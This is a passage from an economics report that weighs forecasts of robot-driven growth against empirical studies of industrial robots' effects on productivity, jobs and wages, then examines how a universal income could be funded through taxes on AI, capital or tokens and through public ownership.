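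Electricity supply outside China takes about 18 years to double at the 4 percent annual growth that Musk gave. Binder expects an automated economy to double electricity supply in about four years and then again in two, because robots would build the power stations. He expects cheap oil to run out after the economy has grown severalfold. A society that stopped burning fossil fuels would have to build solar panels, batteries and nuclear plants instead, and output would then double in closer to two years than one. He is less worried about ore, because mining is only about 1 percent of output and could become much more expensive without slowing growth much.

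The laws of physics allow far more growth than this. *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023) argues that they are "very unlikely" to block explosive growth this century, because production is so far below any fundamental limit. But the paper distinguishes fundamental limits from engineering limits, and Musk's dates depend on the engineering limits.

Factories also need land, buildings and permits, and Tesla's plans show how much an existing site helps. In Fremont, it removed two old car lines and started making robots in the same year. In Texas, it has to put up a new building and expects production to begin around summer 2027. A company that wants to double its factories every year will soon run out of old car plants to convert and will have to build new ones.

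Binder accepts that regulation will slow robots but doubts that it can stop them, because a state or country that allows them would grow rich and its neighbours would follow. This argument is plausible for factories, which owners can put almost anywhere. It is less convincing for power lines and mines, which have to go where the customers or the ore are, and which local opposition can delay for years. Binder thinks work that robots cannot do is less of an obstacle, because people who lose other jobs could move into it.

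### When intelligence grows faster than physical production

Konrad Kording, a neuroscientist, and Ioana Marinescu, an economist, both at the University of Pennsylvania, think that improvements in AI will add less and less to output if physical production lags. *(Artificial) Intelligence Saturation and the Future of Work* (2025) divides the economy into an intelligence sector and a physical sector, which depend on each other because physical work changes the world and intelligence helps people do it well. AI gets cheaper much faster than physical equipment, so firms automate intellectual work first and people move into physical work. In the paper's main simulation, wages rise at first and then fall as automation increases.

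Suppose that, in the formula for weak links, intelligence and physical work each account for half of spending, with an elasticity of substitution of 0.5. Intelligence doubles every year while physical production grows by 5 percent. In the first year output grows by 38 percent, faster than Musk predicts. By the tenth year intelligence has grown about a thousandfold, but output is growing by only 5 percent, the same rate as physical production. Over the decade output rises 3.3-fold.

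To reach Musk's tenfold increase in this example, physical production would have to grow fivefold in ten years, or about 17 percent a year. Binder would accept the arithmetic but disagrees about the 5 percent, because he expects AI to run the machines that build more machines, which would speed up physical production too. The dispute is mainly about robots, so very fast improvement in chatbots would do little to settle it.

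Marinescu has doubted Musk's dates, arguing that robots are still expensive and hard to produce on a large scale, while the cost of AI has fallen quickly. Low purchase prices don't fully resolve this concern, because the cost of a robot's work also depends on how long the robot lasts. Binder's $30,000 robot costs about 70 cents an hour if it works day and night for five years, not counting electricity and repairs. If it wears out after a month, it costs about $41 an hour, more than the worker it replaces, and would have needed another two weeks to pay for itself.

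## What robots have done to productivity, jobs and wages so far

Humanoids have done too little work for anyone to measure their effect on an economy. Industrial robots have been spreading since the early 1990s, and economists have compared the industries, towns and firms that use many of them with those that use few. Most of these studies show that firms produce more after they buy robots. Their findings on jobs differ, mainly because some studies cover only the firms that bought robots, while others also include competitors and the surrounding area.

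### Productivity

Graetz and Michaels (2018), in *Robots at Work*, made the first broad estimate of robots' effect on productivity, using data on industries in 17 countries from 1993 to 2007. Fast-growing industries might have bought the most robots, which would make robots look more useful than they were, so they predicted each industry's robot use from how well its tasks suited robots. They estimated that robots added about 0.36 percentage points a year to labour productivity growth, or about 5 percent over the whole period. That was roughly 15 percent of all productivity growth in those economies, according to *Robots and firms*, an article on the economics site VoxEU.

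This was a large effect for a small investment. *Robots at work boosting productivity without killing jobs*, a summary published by the German labour economics institute IZA, puts robots at just over 2 percent of all capital. But Musk's forecast of 26 percent growth a year is about 70 times the robots' contribution.

The estimate may also be too high. In *Do robots boost productivity?*, Schneider collected more than 1,800 estimates from 81 studies and found strong signs of publication bias, meaning that favourable results were more likely to be published. After allowing for this, he concluded that robots had raised productivity marginally at best. This is a reason not to treat Graetz and Michaels's 0.36 points as a minimum, though it doesn't show that they were wrong.

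### Jobs and wages in American commuting zones

Acemoglu and Restrepo (2020), in *Robots and Jobs*, studied American commuting zones, which are areas where people both live and work. Daron Acemoglu is an economist at MIT, and Restrepo later wrote the model of an economy with AGI. Nobody had counted the robots in each zone, so they estimated its exposure from the industries there:

exposure = sum over industries of (industry's share of local workers × robots added per thousand workers in that industry)

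If a tenth of a town's workers make cars, and carmakers add 50 robots per thousand workers, the car industry adds five robots per thousand workers to the town's exposure. Acemoglu and Restrepo used robot adoption in European countries that were ahead of the United States in adopting robots, so that problems specific to an American industry would not distort the result.

Between 1993 and 2007 the United States added about one robot per thousand workers. In the average commuting zone, the share of the population in work fell by 0.39 percentage points and wages fell by 0.77 percent, relative to a zone with no exposure to robots. That is about six jobs lost per robot. Some of those jobs were in shops, construction and personal services, because people who lost factory wages spent less locally.

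Comparing zones leaves out any benefit that reaches all of them, such as cheaper cars. Acemoglu and Restrepo used a model of trade between zones to add these benefits back. They estimate that, nationally, one more robot per thousand workers lowers the share of people in work by 0.2 percentage points and wages by 0.42 percent. There are roughly 1,650 people for every thousand workers, and 0.2 percent of 1,650 is 3.3, so each additional robot reduces employment by about 3.3 jobs. Unlike the local estimate, this national figure depends on the trade model.

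Their local result held up under several checks. The zones later most exposed to robots were not already doing worse between 1970 and 1990. The effect remained when the car industry was left out, and other kinds of machinery and computing had no similar effect on jobs. The loss was modest, at about one job in 300 over 14 years.

### Why Germany had a different result

Robots don't seem to have the same effect on jobs everywhere. Germany had far more robots per worker than the United States, but they hardly changed its total employment. *The Adjustment of Labor Markets to Robots* (Dauth, Findeisen and colleagues, 2021) applied a similar method to 402 German areas between 1994 and 2014. Each extra robot removed about 1.7 manufacturing jobs but added about two jobs in other sectors.

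The German estimates are imprecise enough that a net loss of two jobs per robot remains possible, although a loss of six is very unlikely. Most of the new jobs were in services that companies buy from other companies, including computing, cleaning and security. Hotels, restaurants and hairdressers gained few jobs.

Dauth and colleagues also followed individual workers through social security records. When robots arrived, German factories moved many workers to new tasks in the same plant, often in better-paid occupations, and hired fewer young people. They rarely dismissed anyone because of robots. Just over half of the shortfall in manufacturing jobs came from young people who would otherwise have started their careers there. Many went into services instead, and more went to university. Average earnings hardly changed, but workers who had to leave their original plant lost income and did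 not easily recover it.

Labour institutions may explain part of the difference from America. In German areas with stronger unions, manufacturing lost about a third as large a share of its jobs as in areas with weaker unions. This comparison is imprecise, and the areas may also differ in other ways.

The effect of robots on jobs also depends on demand. According to *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation*, a September 2026 paper, the economists Adachi, Kawaguchi and Saito found that falling robot prices in Japan raised robot use and employment, because the industries that bought robots could sell more. Japan and Germany export many goods made with robots, so their robots may have replaced some jobs abroad.

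### Firms that buy robots and their competitors

Studies of individual firms usually find more positive effects. *Competing with Robots*, by Acemoglu, Lelarge and Restrepo, compared 598 French manufacturers that bought robots between 2010 and 2015 with almost 55,000 that did not. A Spanish study by Koch, Manuylov and Smolka, published by VoxEU, used an annual survey of about 1,900 manufacturers. *Robots and Workers*, by Acemoglu, Koster and Ozgen (2025), linked Dutch customs and tax records to track which firms imported robots and what happened to their workers.

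| | France, 2010–2015 | Spain, 1990–2016 | Netherlands, 2009–2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output of firms that bought robots | +20% (value added) | +20 to 25% | +15% |
| Jobs at those firms | +10.9% (hours worked) | About +10% | +4% |
| Labour's share at those firms | −4.3 points | −5 to −7 points | −5 points |
| Pay at those firms | +0.9% an hour | No change on average | Up for some workers, down for others |
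| Firms whose competitors bought robots | 2.5% fewer jobs for each 10-point rise in competitors' adoption | 10% fewer jobs when robot users go from none to half of industry sales | Fewer jobs, higher wages |

These firms were already different before they bought robots. In France only 1 percent of manufacturers bought any, but they employed 20 percent of the sector's workers. The Spanish buyers were already larger and more productive, so Koch and colleagues compared them with similar firms that had not bought robots. Some of the growth in all three countries may still come from firms that would have expanded anyway. The Dutch data also set a low threshold for counting a firm as a robot user, about €2,500 worth of imported robots, although other thresholds gave similar results.

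A larger problem with studying only the firms that use robots is that a firm can grow by taking customers from its competitors. Suppose two furniture makers each employ 100 people. One buys robots, cuts its prices and hires ten more people, while the other loses customers and dismisses 25. A study of the firm with robots would find a 10 percent increase in jobs, even though the two firms together would have lost 7.5 percent of their jobs. Comparing the two firms would make robots look even better, because the competitor's losses would add to the apparent gain.

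That is roughly what happened in France. In their conference draft, the French researchers found that a 20-percentage-point rise in robot adoption in an industry went with 1.6 percent fewer jobs across robot buyers and their competitors combined. MIT News reported a figure of 3.2 percent from the version for publication. So robots can help a firm to hire even while employment in its industry falls.

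In the United States, job gains and losses from robots may cancel out. *Robots and Work* (Adrianto, Ben-Ner and Urtasun, 2025) examined manufacturing plants from 2010 to 2022. Plants that adopted robots employed about 15 percent more people than similar plants that didn't, and the plants without robots lost workers. The effect on employment in each industry as a whole was negligible. This does not necessarily conflict with Acemoglu and Restrepo's result, because the newer study covers later years and leaves out the shops and builders that depend on factory wages.

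*Robots vs. workers* (Guarascio, Piccirillo and Reljic, 2025) pooled earlier estimates and found that robots had minimal effects on employment and wages overall, with worse results in the United States, in manufacturing and in middle-skilled jobs. *Robots and wages* (2025) combined 2,468 estimates from 55 papers and found an average effect close to zero. It also found evidence that researchers who study the United States are more likely to publish negative results, so American losses may be somewhat smaller than the best-known papers suggest.

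### Who received the gains

Consumers received some of the gain through lower prices. Graetz and Michaels found that robots lowered the prices industries charged, and a study of French exporters found that those that bought robots cut their export prices. Neither study shows how the total gain was split between buyers, owners and workers.

Most of the extra income at firms that adopted robots did not go to workers. For example, a Dutch firm with €100 of value added and an assumed labour share of 65 percent pays its workers €65 in total. If its value added rises by 15 percent and its labour share falls to 60 percent, workers' total pay rises to €69, while the remaining income rises from €35 to €46. The firm has to pay for the robots out of that €46, so the owners don't keep all of it as profit.

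Hourly pay in France rose by only about 1 percent when output per hour rose by 10 percent. Acemoglu and colleagues compare this with earlier research on firms that obtained valuable patents, where a similar rise in productivity would have raised pay by about 3.5 percent. They expected the difference because robots, unlike most patents, do work that employees used to do.

The average also combines losses for some workers with gains for others. In the Netherlands, Acemoglu and colleagues compared people whose tasks robots could take over, such as routine factory workers, with people in other jobs. After a firm adopted robots, wages fell by 5.4 percent for the routine workers and rose by 3.4 percent for the others. Much of that gap arose because these firms already employed people with higher earning potential in the jobs that robots could not do. When the researchers followed the same individuals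 over time, the loss was 1 percent and the gain 1.5 percent. Routine workers were also less likely to stay in work, so the fall in their wages understates what they lost.

Taxpayers may pay for some of these losses. According to *Robots and the Public Finance of Disability Insurance* (2026), Di Giacomo and Lerch found that some people who stopped working after robots arrived later received disability benefits. The paper also describes work by Gunadi and Ryu, who found fewer work disabilities and better self-reported health where robots spread, probably because the robots took over heavy tasks. The total cost of benefits could therefore rise or fall.

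### Care robots in Japanese nursing homes

Work in nursing homes is closer to what Musk expects personal robots to do. *Robots and Labor in Nursing Homes*, by Lee, Iizuka and Eggleston, surveyed Japanese homes that used robots to monitor residents or help them move. Homes with robots employed more people and found it easier to keep them, especially care workers without regular contracts. As robots took over some tasks, staff spent more of their time on work that needs human contact.

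ITIF's *Robot Adoption in Nursing Homes Is Positively Correlated With Productivity* (2024), a summary by an American technology think tank, reports that productivity and revenue were 2 percent higher after homes adopted robots. Pressure ulcers, which residents develop when nobody turns them often enough, fell by 26 percent. The number of full-time care workers fell by 3 percent even though total employment rose, so the robots may have helped homes replace full-time posts with less secure ones. A working paper by Eggleston, Lee and colleagues (2026) also found that the extra care workers and nurses had flexible contracts.

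Homes that were already growing may have been more likely to buy robots, so these results do not prove that robots created the jobs. Japan also has a severe shortage of care workers, so a robot that frees an hour of a nurse's time is more likely to make up for missing staff than to replace a worker. Stanford University (2026) reported that the latest version of the research, published in August 2026, concluded that robots eased shortages without necessarily displacing workers or lowering the quality of care.

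In a later summary of their work, however, Lee and colleagues noted more falls in homes with robots that help residents move about, perhaps because frail people tried to do more. The 2 percent productivity gain is also far smaller than the gain needed for one person to do the work of many.

### Whether robots show up in national statistics

In the first half of 2026, American productivity was rising, real hourly pay had slipped and labour's share of income was at a record low. These figures look like those of an economy in which machines raise output and owners keep most of the gain.

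Robots probably explain only a small part of the latest annual rise in productivity, which was 2.8 percent. If they still added 0.36 percentage points a year, they would account for about an eighth of it. The rest could come from AI software, other investment or the ordinary ups and downs of the economy, and the national totals don't show how much each contributed.

Humanoid robots are too few to have had a visible effect. Even if every one shipped in 2025 and 2026 did the work of four full-time employees, which none does, together they would add less than 0.01 percent to the world's workforce.

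The effect of industrial robots on employment would also be hard to see. Acemoglu and colleagues report that the United States had 149 robots per 10,000 industrial workers in 2014 and 255 in 2020. If about a tenth of all workers are industrial, that is roughly one more robot per thousand workers in six years, an increase that took 14 years after 1993. At the national estimate of 3.3 jobs lost per robot, the share of people in work would fall by another 0.2 percentage points, much less than it changes in recessions and recoveries.

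The effect of robots is easier to see in the labour share of a single sector. The labour share in French manufacturing fell by 0.7 points between 2010 and 2015. Acemoglu and colleagues calculated that the movement of business to a small group of firms with robots, whose labour shares were falling, lowered it by 1.26 points. Without that movement it would have risen, because the typical manufacturer was paying workers a larger share of its income.

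### What carries over to general-purpose robots

Studies of individual firms come closest to testing Musk's claim about the contractor. Firms that bought robots grew at the expense of those that did not, as the first contractors with robots would. But their output rose by 15 to 25 percent, and average hourly pay barely changed in France and did not change in Spain. These firms automated only a few of their tasks, so their results are weak evidence about a contractor whose robots can do 95 percent of a renovation.

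The estimates of jobs lost per robot apply only to small numbers of robots. An American economy ten times larger might need about 360 million general-purpose robots. If each one eliminated 3.3 jobs, the total would be almost 1.2 billion, about seven times the number of jobs in the country. Before then, wages, prices and the kinds of work people do would have changed too much for an estimate based on data from 1990 to 2007 to apply.

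Industrial robots were also concentrated in a few industries. Carmakers had 38 percent of them in the period that Acemoglu and Restrepo studied, and electronics firms had another 15 percent. About two thirds of a robot's cost went to local specialists who installed, programmed and maintained it, so each robot created some work. A robot that an untrained owner can set up would create much less.

Low-paid workers would probably face the most competition from robots. *How exposed is work to robotics?* (2026) scores occupations by how far robots could do their tasks. Scores are highest in jobs that require little education or creativity, and tend to be higher in low-wage jobs. A high score doesn't necessarily mean that jobs will be lost. Acemoglu and Restrepo point out that earlier lists of this kind leave out how the rest of the economy responds when a task becomes cheaper.

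In Germany, new service jobs made up for the jobs lost in factories. Many were in cleaning and security, which the factory robots of the time could not do. Companies now hope to sell general-purpose robots for this kind of work. If those robots become good at it, the next workers displaced will need to find other kinds of work.

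## How a high income for everyone could be paid for

If robots take over cleaning and security work and the people who did it can't find other work, they will need an income that doesn't come from wages. The size of a universal payment depends on output per person and the share of that output the government collects to fund it.

American output is between $32 trillion and $33 trillion a year, or roughly $95,000 for each of some 342 million residents. Nayebi (2025), in *When Do AI Gains Become Broadly Shareable?*, asks when AI could fund a transfer of 11 percent of output, which in 2024 would have given every adult $12,000. Today the same share would come to about $3.6 trillion, or roughly $10,500 for every resident, children included. The official poverty line for a person living alone is about $16,000, so this is a basic income and not a high one. To pay everyone about $100,000 out of the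 same 11 percent, the economy would have to be ten times as large. At a growth rate g, that takes

years = ln(10) / ln(1 + g)

| Growth per year | Years until the economy is ten times as large | 11 percent of output per person after ten years |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 116 | $12,700 |
| 4.3% | 55 | $15,900 |
| 10% | 24 | $27,100 |
| 26% | 10 | $105,000 |

These figures hold prices and population constant. Output grew at an annual rate of 4.3 percent in the third quarter of 2026, up from 2.2 percent in the second, according to the Bureau of Economic Analysis' *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026). Musk's forecast requires growth of 26 percent, and no large economy has come near that for a decade.

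If the government paid out a third of output instead of 11 percent, the economy would need to be only 3.2 times as large as it is now to pay each person $100,000. Reaching that size would take 59 years at 2 percent growth or five years at 26 percent. But American governments at all levels now collect roughly a quarter of output in taxes, and they already spend it on other things.

Very fast growth would also limit how much of the payment people could spend. In the earlier example where machines took three years to produce their own value, growth of 26 percent a year left people only 7 percent of output to consume. A transfer of 11 percent of output would exceed that, so recipients would have to invest much of the money instead of spending it.

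### Gross cost and net cost

The **gross cost** of a universal income is the total of all the cheques. The **net cost** is the amount that moves from people who lose money under the scheme to people who gain. The net cost is much smaller because most people who receive the cheque also pay tax towards it.

Suppose five people have an average income of $95,000, and the government takes 11 percent of each income and shares the money equally.

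| Income | Tax | Payment | Change in income |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10,000 | $1,100 | $10,450 | +$9,350 |
| $30,000 | $3,300 | $10,450 | +$7,150 |
| $60,000 | $6,600 | $10,450 | +$3,850 |
| $100,000 | $11,000 | $10,450 | −$550 |
| $275,000 | $30,250 | $10,450 | −$19,800 |

The gross cost is 11 percent of the group's income, but only $20,350 changes hands, which is 4.3 percent.

Widerquist and Jack Rossbach, of Georgetown University in Qatar, estimate that a universal income just large enough to end official poverty in the United States would cost 2.67 percent of output. This must be a net cost, because 2.67 percent of output spread over the whole population is about $2,500 each, far below the poverty line. The cost was over 9 percent half a century ago, and has fallen because the economy has grown while the government raises the poverty line only in step with prices. On these figures, ending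 official poverty doesn't depend on robots. Widerquist thinks 9 percent of output would now pay for "a pretty high UBI". He also argues that people already need a UBI, because low wages and insecure work have been a problem for decades, even without mass unemployment.

A low net cost requires high tax rates on modest earnings. If the payment is $16,000 and other income is taxed at 50 percent, a single person is a net recipient until she earns $32,000. At 25 percent, she is a net recipient until she earns $64,000, so many more people are net recipients and the rest have to pay more.

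Net cost also stays low only while most people have incomes of their own to tax. In the earlier ten-person economy, where one resident owns the robots and nobody else has work, the government taxes the owner 40 baskets and pays each resident four. The gross cost is 40 baskets and the net cost is 36, because the owner gets four back. In a country without wages, the net cost of a universal high income would therefore be almost as high as the gross cost.

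### How much AI income the government would have to collect

Aran Nayebi, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, has tried to calculate how good AI must become to pay for the 11 percent transfer. He assumes that machines can do a fixed 42 percent of tasks and that AI creates no new jobs. In his model, γ is the productivity of machines on those tasks relative to automation before AI, so γ = 1 means that AI has not made the machines more productive.

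He then works out what share of output goes to the owners of those machines:

machine share = (0.42 × γ)^(1/σ) × (K/Y)^(1 − 1/σ)

Here σ is the elasticity of substitution between tasks, which he sets at 0.66, and K/Y is the value of the capital stock divided by annual output, about 3.3. With γ = 1, the machines' share is about 15 percent.

The government can't collect all of that. Nayebi assumes that 60 percent of AI income goes on computing, energy, safety and compliance, and that the government captures 14.5 percent of the rest, based on the effective federal corporate tax rate. The government would then collect 0.145 × 0.4, or 5.8 cents of each dollar of AI income. The transfer is affordable once the machines' share multiplied by 5.8 percent reaches 11 percent of output. Solving for γ, machines would have to be 5.6 times as productive as before AI. Other assumptions about running costs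 give values between 4.8 and 7.6.

If the government captured a third of AI income after costs, the threshold would fall to 3.2. The threshold is proportional to capture raised to the power −0.66, so early increases lower it most. Doubling the rate again, to two thirds, would lower it only to about 2. Nayebi concludes that a moderate rise in public capture can substitute for a great deal of technical progress, and that nationalising AI companies would add little. Using each country's headline tax rate, he puts the threshold at 3.5 for Japan, 4.2 for Norway and 7.7 for the United Arab Emirates, though the Emirates also earn income from large public investment funds.

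These thresholds fail a simple check. If the government gets 5.8 cents of each dollar of AI income, raising 11 percent of output requires AI income equal to 190 percent of output, but owners can't earn more than the whole economy produces. The formula allows this because it doesn't cap AI income at 100 percent of output. With one-third capture, AI income would have to be 83 percent of output, which is possible but close to full automation.

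When σ is below one, raising γ in Nayebi's production function lowers total output if the numbers of machines and workers stay the same. So γ behaves more like the weight of automated tasks in the economy than like their productivity, and engineers could not use "5.6 times as productive" as a target.

His conclusion about capture still holds, and becomes stronger. On his assumptions about tax and costs, the government could never collect more than 5.8 percent of output from AI, however capable the machines became. At today's output, that is about $5,500 a person. Better AI makes the economy larger, but only taxes or public ownership can raise the government's share of it.

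Nayebi also finds that monopoly makes the transfer easier to fund because there is more profit to tax, although high prices leave customers worse off. Two of Musk's routes to a high income, falling prices and federal cheques, therefore conflict. Strong competition between robot makers would lower prices but leave little profit to pay for the cheques.

### What to tax

Governments have relied on taxing work. Taxes make up about a third of what it costs to employ someone across the rich countries of the OECD, according to *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (Wossnig, 2026). When an employer spends $60,000 on a worker, about $20,000 therefore goes to the government. If a robot does the same job for $12,000, a 14.5 percent profit tax raises about $7,000 if the employer keeps the saving as profit, and nothing if competition passes it to customers. Either way, the government loses revenue just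 as more people need its help.

American politicians and businesspeople proposed several replacements in 2026. The investor Mark Cuban suggested a federal charge per token, the small unit of text AI companies use to measure usage. Mallory McMorrow, a Senate candidate in Michigan, wanted a token tax to pay for a fund for workers. Gabriel Weinberg, who runs the search company DuckDuckGo, proposed a 10 percent surcharge on token bills, with the money reserved for people who lose their jobs. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, raised the idea of a 3 percent levy on revenue from AI models. Senator Elizabeth Warren argued for a tax on the energy that data centres use.

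These taxes could help displaced workers, but they couldn't fund a high income for everybody. A 3 percent levy on AI companies' revenue would raise 11 percent of output only if that revenue were 3.7 times the country's entire output. Even a 10 percent surcharge on AI bills would raise that much only if the bills were slightly larger than the economy.

The commentator Dave Friedman points out that AI companies could reduce a charge per token without doing less work, because they decide how their software divides text into tokens. The price of a token has also been falling by a factor of about 200 a year. At that rate, a tax of $1 per million tokens that starts at 10 percent of a $10 price would be 2,000 percent of a five-cent price a year later. A tax on revenue avoids both problems, since it rises and falls with what customers pay.

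In *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI*, Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka (2026) object to token taxes for another reason. In their model, production needs physical capital, including robots and computer chips, and thinking, which either people or AI can supply. Once AI can do all the thinking, hardware becomes the bottleneck because software is easy to copy. Hardware owners then receive nearly all income, and AI software's share falls towards zero. A token tax might raise useful money in the early years, but it would end up taxing the part of the economy that earns least. They favour taxing capital or giving people a share of it.

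Wossnig reaches almost the opposite conclusion. In his simulation, anyone can build more robots and servers, so competition reduces the profit on them. The trained AI model stays scarce, so its owner can charge well above cost. He therefore recommends taxing AI revenue.

Much of the disagreement arises because Growiec and colleagues measure all the income that goes to owners, while Wossnig measures only the surplus above the cost of supplying the machines. In the one-for-one model, robots and other capital earned almost all income, even though each robot earned only enough to cover its cost. A tax on that income raises a lot of money but discourages people from building more robots. A tax on the surplus does less harm, but it raises money only if a surplus exists.

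| Source of money | What it reaches | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Tax on all capital income | Robots, chips, buildings and company profits | Owners may invest less or move capital abroad |
| Robot tax | Robots at work inside the country | Misses profits from the software that runs them |
| Levy on AI revenue | What customers in the country pay for AI | Companies may record the sales elsewhere |
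| Consumption tax | Everything people buy | Takes a larger share of income from the poor |
| Land or energy tax | Things that owners cannot hide or move | Natural resources earn only about 5 percent of income |
| Permits for new robots and chips | Machines before anyone builds them | Requires a limit on how many robots there are |

Consumption taxes do not discourage investment. Growiec and colleagues cite work by the economists Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood, who think these taxes could be the main source of money while wages are shrinking but still matter. The taxes would fail later if machines used most of the output to build more machines, because they fall only on what people consume.

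The permit idea comes from the AI Futures Project, a research group. Its *Plan A* would cap the total production of robots and computing power, auction permits to build them and pay the proceeds to everyone as a "Citizen's Dividend". Growiec and colleagues treat this as a capital tax that is harder to evade, because companies pay before they build. But the permits are valuable only because the cap keeps robots scarce, so the dividend would come partly from limiting the abundance that Musk wants.

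Whichever tax funds it, the payment has to rise with the economy. A fixed payment of $10,500 would fall from 11 percent of output per person today to about 1 percent after ten years of 26 percent annual growth.

### Public ownership

A government can also own part of the companies and pay out the returns. Economists call a version of this "universal basic capital", in which everybody holds a stake in the country's capital and receives income from it. Growiec and colleagues regard it as the most direct remedy for inequality, because it changes who owns the machines. The income also grows with the capital, so nobody has to vote for an increase. They add that people must not be able to sell their stakes, or ownership would concentrate again. One 2025 proposal would make large firms give part of their shares to a public fund, which would issue equal "supershares" to everyone.

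The best-known example is Alaska, which saves part of its oil income in a permanent fund and has paid residents a yearly dividend since 1982. In recent years the dividend has ranged from about $1,000 to a little over $3,000, from a fund worth more than $100,000 per resident. Norway's oil fund is worth roughly $350,000 per person. The government can spend about 3 percent of it a year, around $10,500 a person, but it puts the money into the general budget instead of sending cheques. That amount could pay almost exactly the basic income described above, but it comes from one of the largest public funds in the world, built from oil in a country of under six million people.

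A fund that paid out 5 percent a year would need about $209,000 per American to pay each of them $10,500 a year. That is roughly $71 trillion in total, comparable to the value of all the companies listed on American stock markets. At the same rate, the 5 percent stake that OpenAI reportedly offered the government would pay each American about $6 a year.

The government could build a fund gradually. If it saved 1 percent of output each year, or $950 a person, and earned a steady 5 percent, the fund would reach $209,000 a person in about 51 years. With a 20 percent return, it would take about 21 years. The government has good reason to begin before robots raise the return on capital, because shares will probably cost more once investors expect the boom. Making companies hand over shares would be faster, but the present owners would bear the cost, and people might hesitate to start new companies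 if they expected the same treatment.

### Whom "universal" would cover

A universal income paid by the United States would go to people in the United States. The companies that own the leading AI models are mostly American or Chinese, and Chinese firms make nearly all of today's humanoid robots. Most countries would buy their robots and AI software from abroad.

Wossnig, a researcher at University College London, simulated a country in that position, using Britain as his example. A foreign company supplies the AI and charges British firms a licence fee well above its costs. The fee counts as a business expense, so it reduces taxable profit in Britain, and the money leaves the country. In his main scenario these fees come to 13 percent of output every year. The foreign owner spends the money on British assets and ends up owning about 70 percent of the capital stock.

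He then tried several taxes. Britain's output is now about £45,000 a person, which gives an idea of what each would pay.

| Policy | Money raised, share of output | Per person at today's output | Capital in foreign hands |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 69% |
| 15 percent tax on robot income | 1.5% | £675 | 64% |
| 10 percent levy on AI revenue | 3.7% | £1,665 | 51% |
| 30 percent tax on licence fees leaving the country | 4.0% | £1,800 | 40% |
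| Robot tax and AI levy together, with the servers in Britain | 5.2% | £2,340 | 48% |

The robot tax is easy to collect, because a robot has to be in the country to work there, but it doesn't cover the licence fees. It would also miss any separate charge for the software that runs the robots. If the maker charges for that software separately, as Tesla does with its monthly subscription for the Cybercab, the income that goes abroad roughly doubles to a quarter of output.

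Wossnig's simulation assumes that the AI owner's fee takes a quarter of the value produced in office-type work. This is a guess, and the leading AI companies were still losing money when he wrote. Competition from free models could shrink the fee, which would help British ownership but leave the Treasury with little to tax. When he let the owner record its income in a low-tax country, revenue from the full set of taxes fell from 7.6 to 5.3 percent of output. When he let the owner respond to the taxes by supplying less AI, output fell by about a fifth. The ranking of the taxes was the same for every size of fee he tried, so it is more reliable than the amounts.

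The United States would find it easier to fund a high income for everyone than countries that import AI, because the owners of AI live there and ordinary taxes on wealth, dividends and capital gains can apply to them. An importing country can't tax those owners' wealth, so it has to tax what its own residents pay for the service.

A high income for the whole world would take far more growth. World output is roughly $14,000 a person, and 11 percent of that is about $1,500. If the world economy grew tenfold and every government took part, the payment would be about $15,000. Paying $100,000 to each of 8.2 billion people would take about seven times what the world now produces, with nothing left for investment or public services. Growiec and colleagues note that a universal income would probably need international coordination for practical reasons alone, because owners could otherwise move their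 capital to countries that didn't tax it. Musk's promise of a high income for everyone includes no way to move money between countries.

### Who will buy the products

A universal income seems to answer Diamandis's question about who would buy the robots' products, since it gives everyone money to spend. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas (2026) accept in *The AI Layoff Trap* that it would support spending, but argue that it would not stop firms from replacing too many workers.

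The argument is about an industry with several competing firms whose workers are also customers. Suppose a task costs $100 when a person does it and $30 when AI does it, so automating it saves $70. The displaced worker recovers 30 percent of her lost pay elsewhere and would have spent half of the rest on the industry's products, so the industry loses $35 in sales. If there are seven firms, the one that automated loses only $5 of that, and its competitors lose the other $30. When deciding whether to automate, that firm therefore compares the $70 saving with its own $5 loss.

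If the cost of automating a task with AI rises steadily from nothing for the easiest task to $100 for the hardest, each firm automates 65 percent of its tasks. Under a binding agreement, firms would automate only 35 percent, and both their profits and their workers' total pay would be higher. Every firm may foresee this and still automate, because other firms' layoffs reduce its sales whatever it does. The problem gets worse with more competitors, since each firm bears a smaller share of the sales lost to its own layoffs.

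In the model, only a tax on each automated task corrects the problem completely. Here the right tax is $30, the loss each firm imposes on its competitors, and it lowers automation to 35 percent. A universal income raises profits and living standards, but it adds the same amount to the industry's sales whether or not a firm automates the next task, so the firm still compares $70 with $5. A tax on profits doesn't help, because a 50 percent tax halves both numbers. Payments only to displaced workers, such as wage insurance, would help somewhat because they replace part of the lost spending.

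Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas are right that an unconditional payment doesn't change a firm's choice between a worker and a machine. It is much less certain that firms automate too much. In the basic version of their model, the industry keeps making the same quantity of goods, so the price falls when workers spend less. They count the lower price as a loss to firms but not as a gain to customers, and falling prices are one of the ways Musk expects people to become rich. The basic version also assumes that owners spend nothing on the industry's products. If owners spend some of their profits on those products, the problem gets smaller but doesn't disappear. However, as Imas told Patel, money that owners don't spend on one industry's goods usually goes to another industry or into investment.

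Bayraktar (2026), in *Automation, Income Incidence, and Capital Accumulation in Incomplete Markets*, finds that automation can raise or lower total consumption. Consumption falls if AI makes existing equipment obsolete, makes it harder for low-skilled workers to move up and enriches only a few owners. It rises if productivity gains are large and more households own the proceeds. Using rough American data, he places the United States near the boundary between these outcomes, but he chose several of the key numbers for illustration rather than estimating them.

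A universal high income depends on robots producing far more than people do now, and the automation tax delays that by discouraging firms from using them. The tax makes most sense in the early years, when a machine may be only slightly cheaper than the worker it replaces.

### The national debt

Musk thinks only AI and robots can solve the US national debt. In February 2026 he told Patel and Collison that without them the country was "1,000% going to go bankrupt". He said he had pushed for spending cuts partly out of concern about waste and fraud and partly to buy time for the technology. The debt then stood at $38.5 trillion (Ma, 2026, *Elon Musk warns the U.S. is ‘1,000% going to go bankrupt’*).

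The government's debt is about 118 percent of a year's output. If the economy grew tenfold at constant prices and the government stopped borrowing, growth would solve the problem by shrinking the debt to about 12 percent of output.

But Musk also expects prices to fall. If output grows tenfold and prices fall by 90 percent, annual output is still worth about $32 trillion, and the debt is still 118 percent of it. Each dollar the government owes would buy ten times as much, and Ma likewise objects that deflation increases the real burden of debt. So robots would pay off the debt only if prices fell much less than Musk predicts. Interest rates would matter too, because investors who could earn 26 percent a year from robots would not lend to the government at 4 percent.

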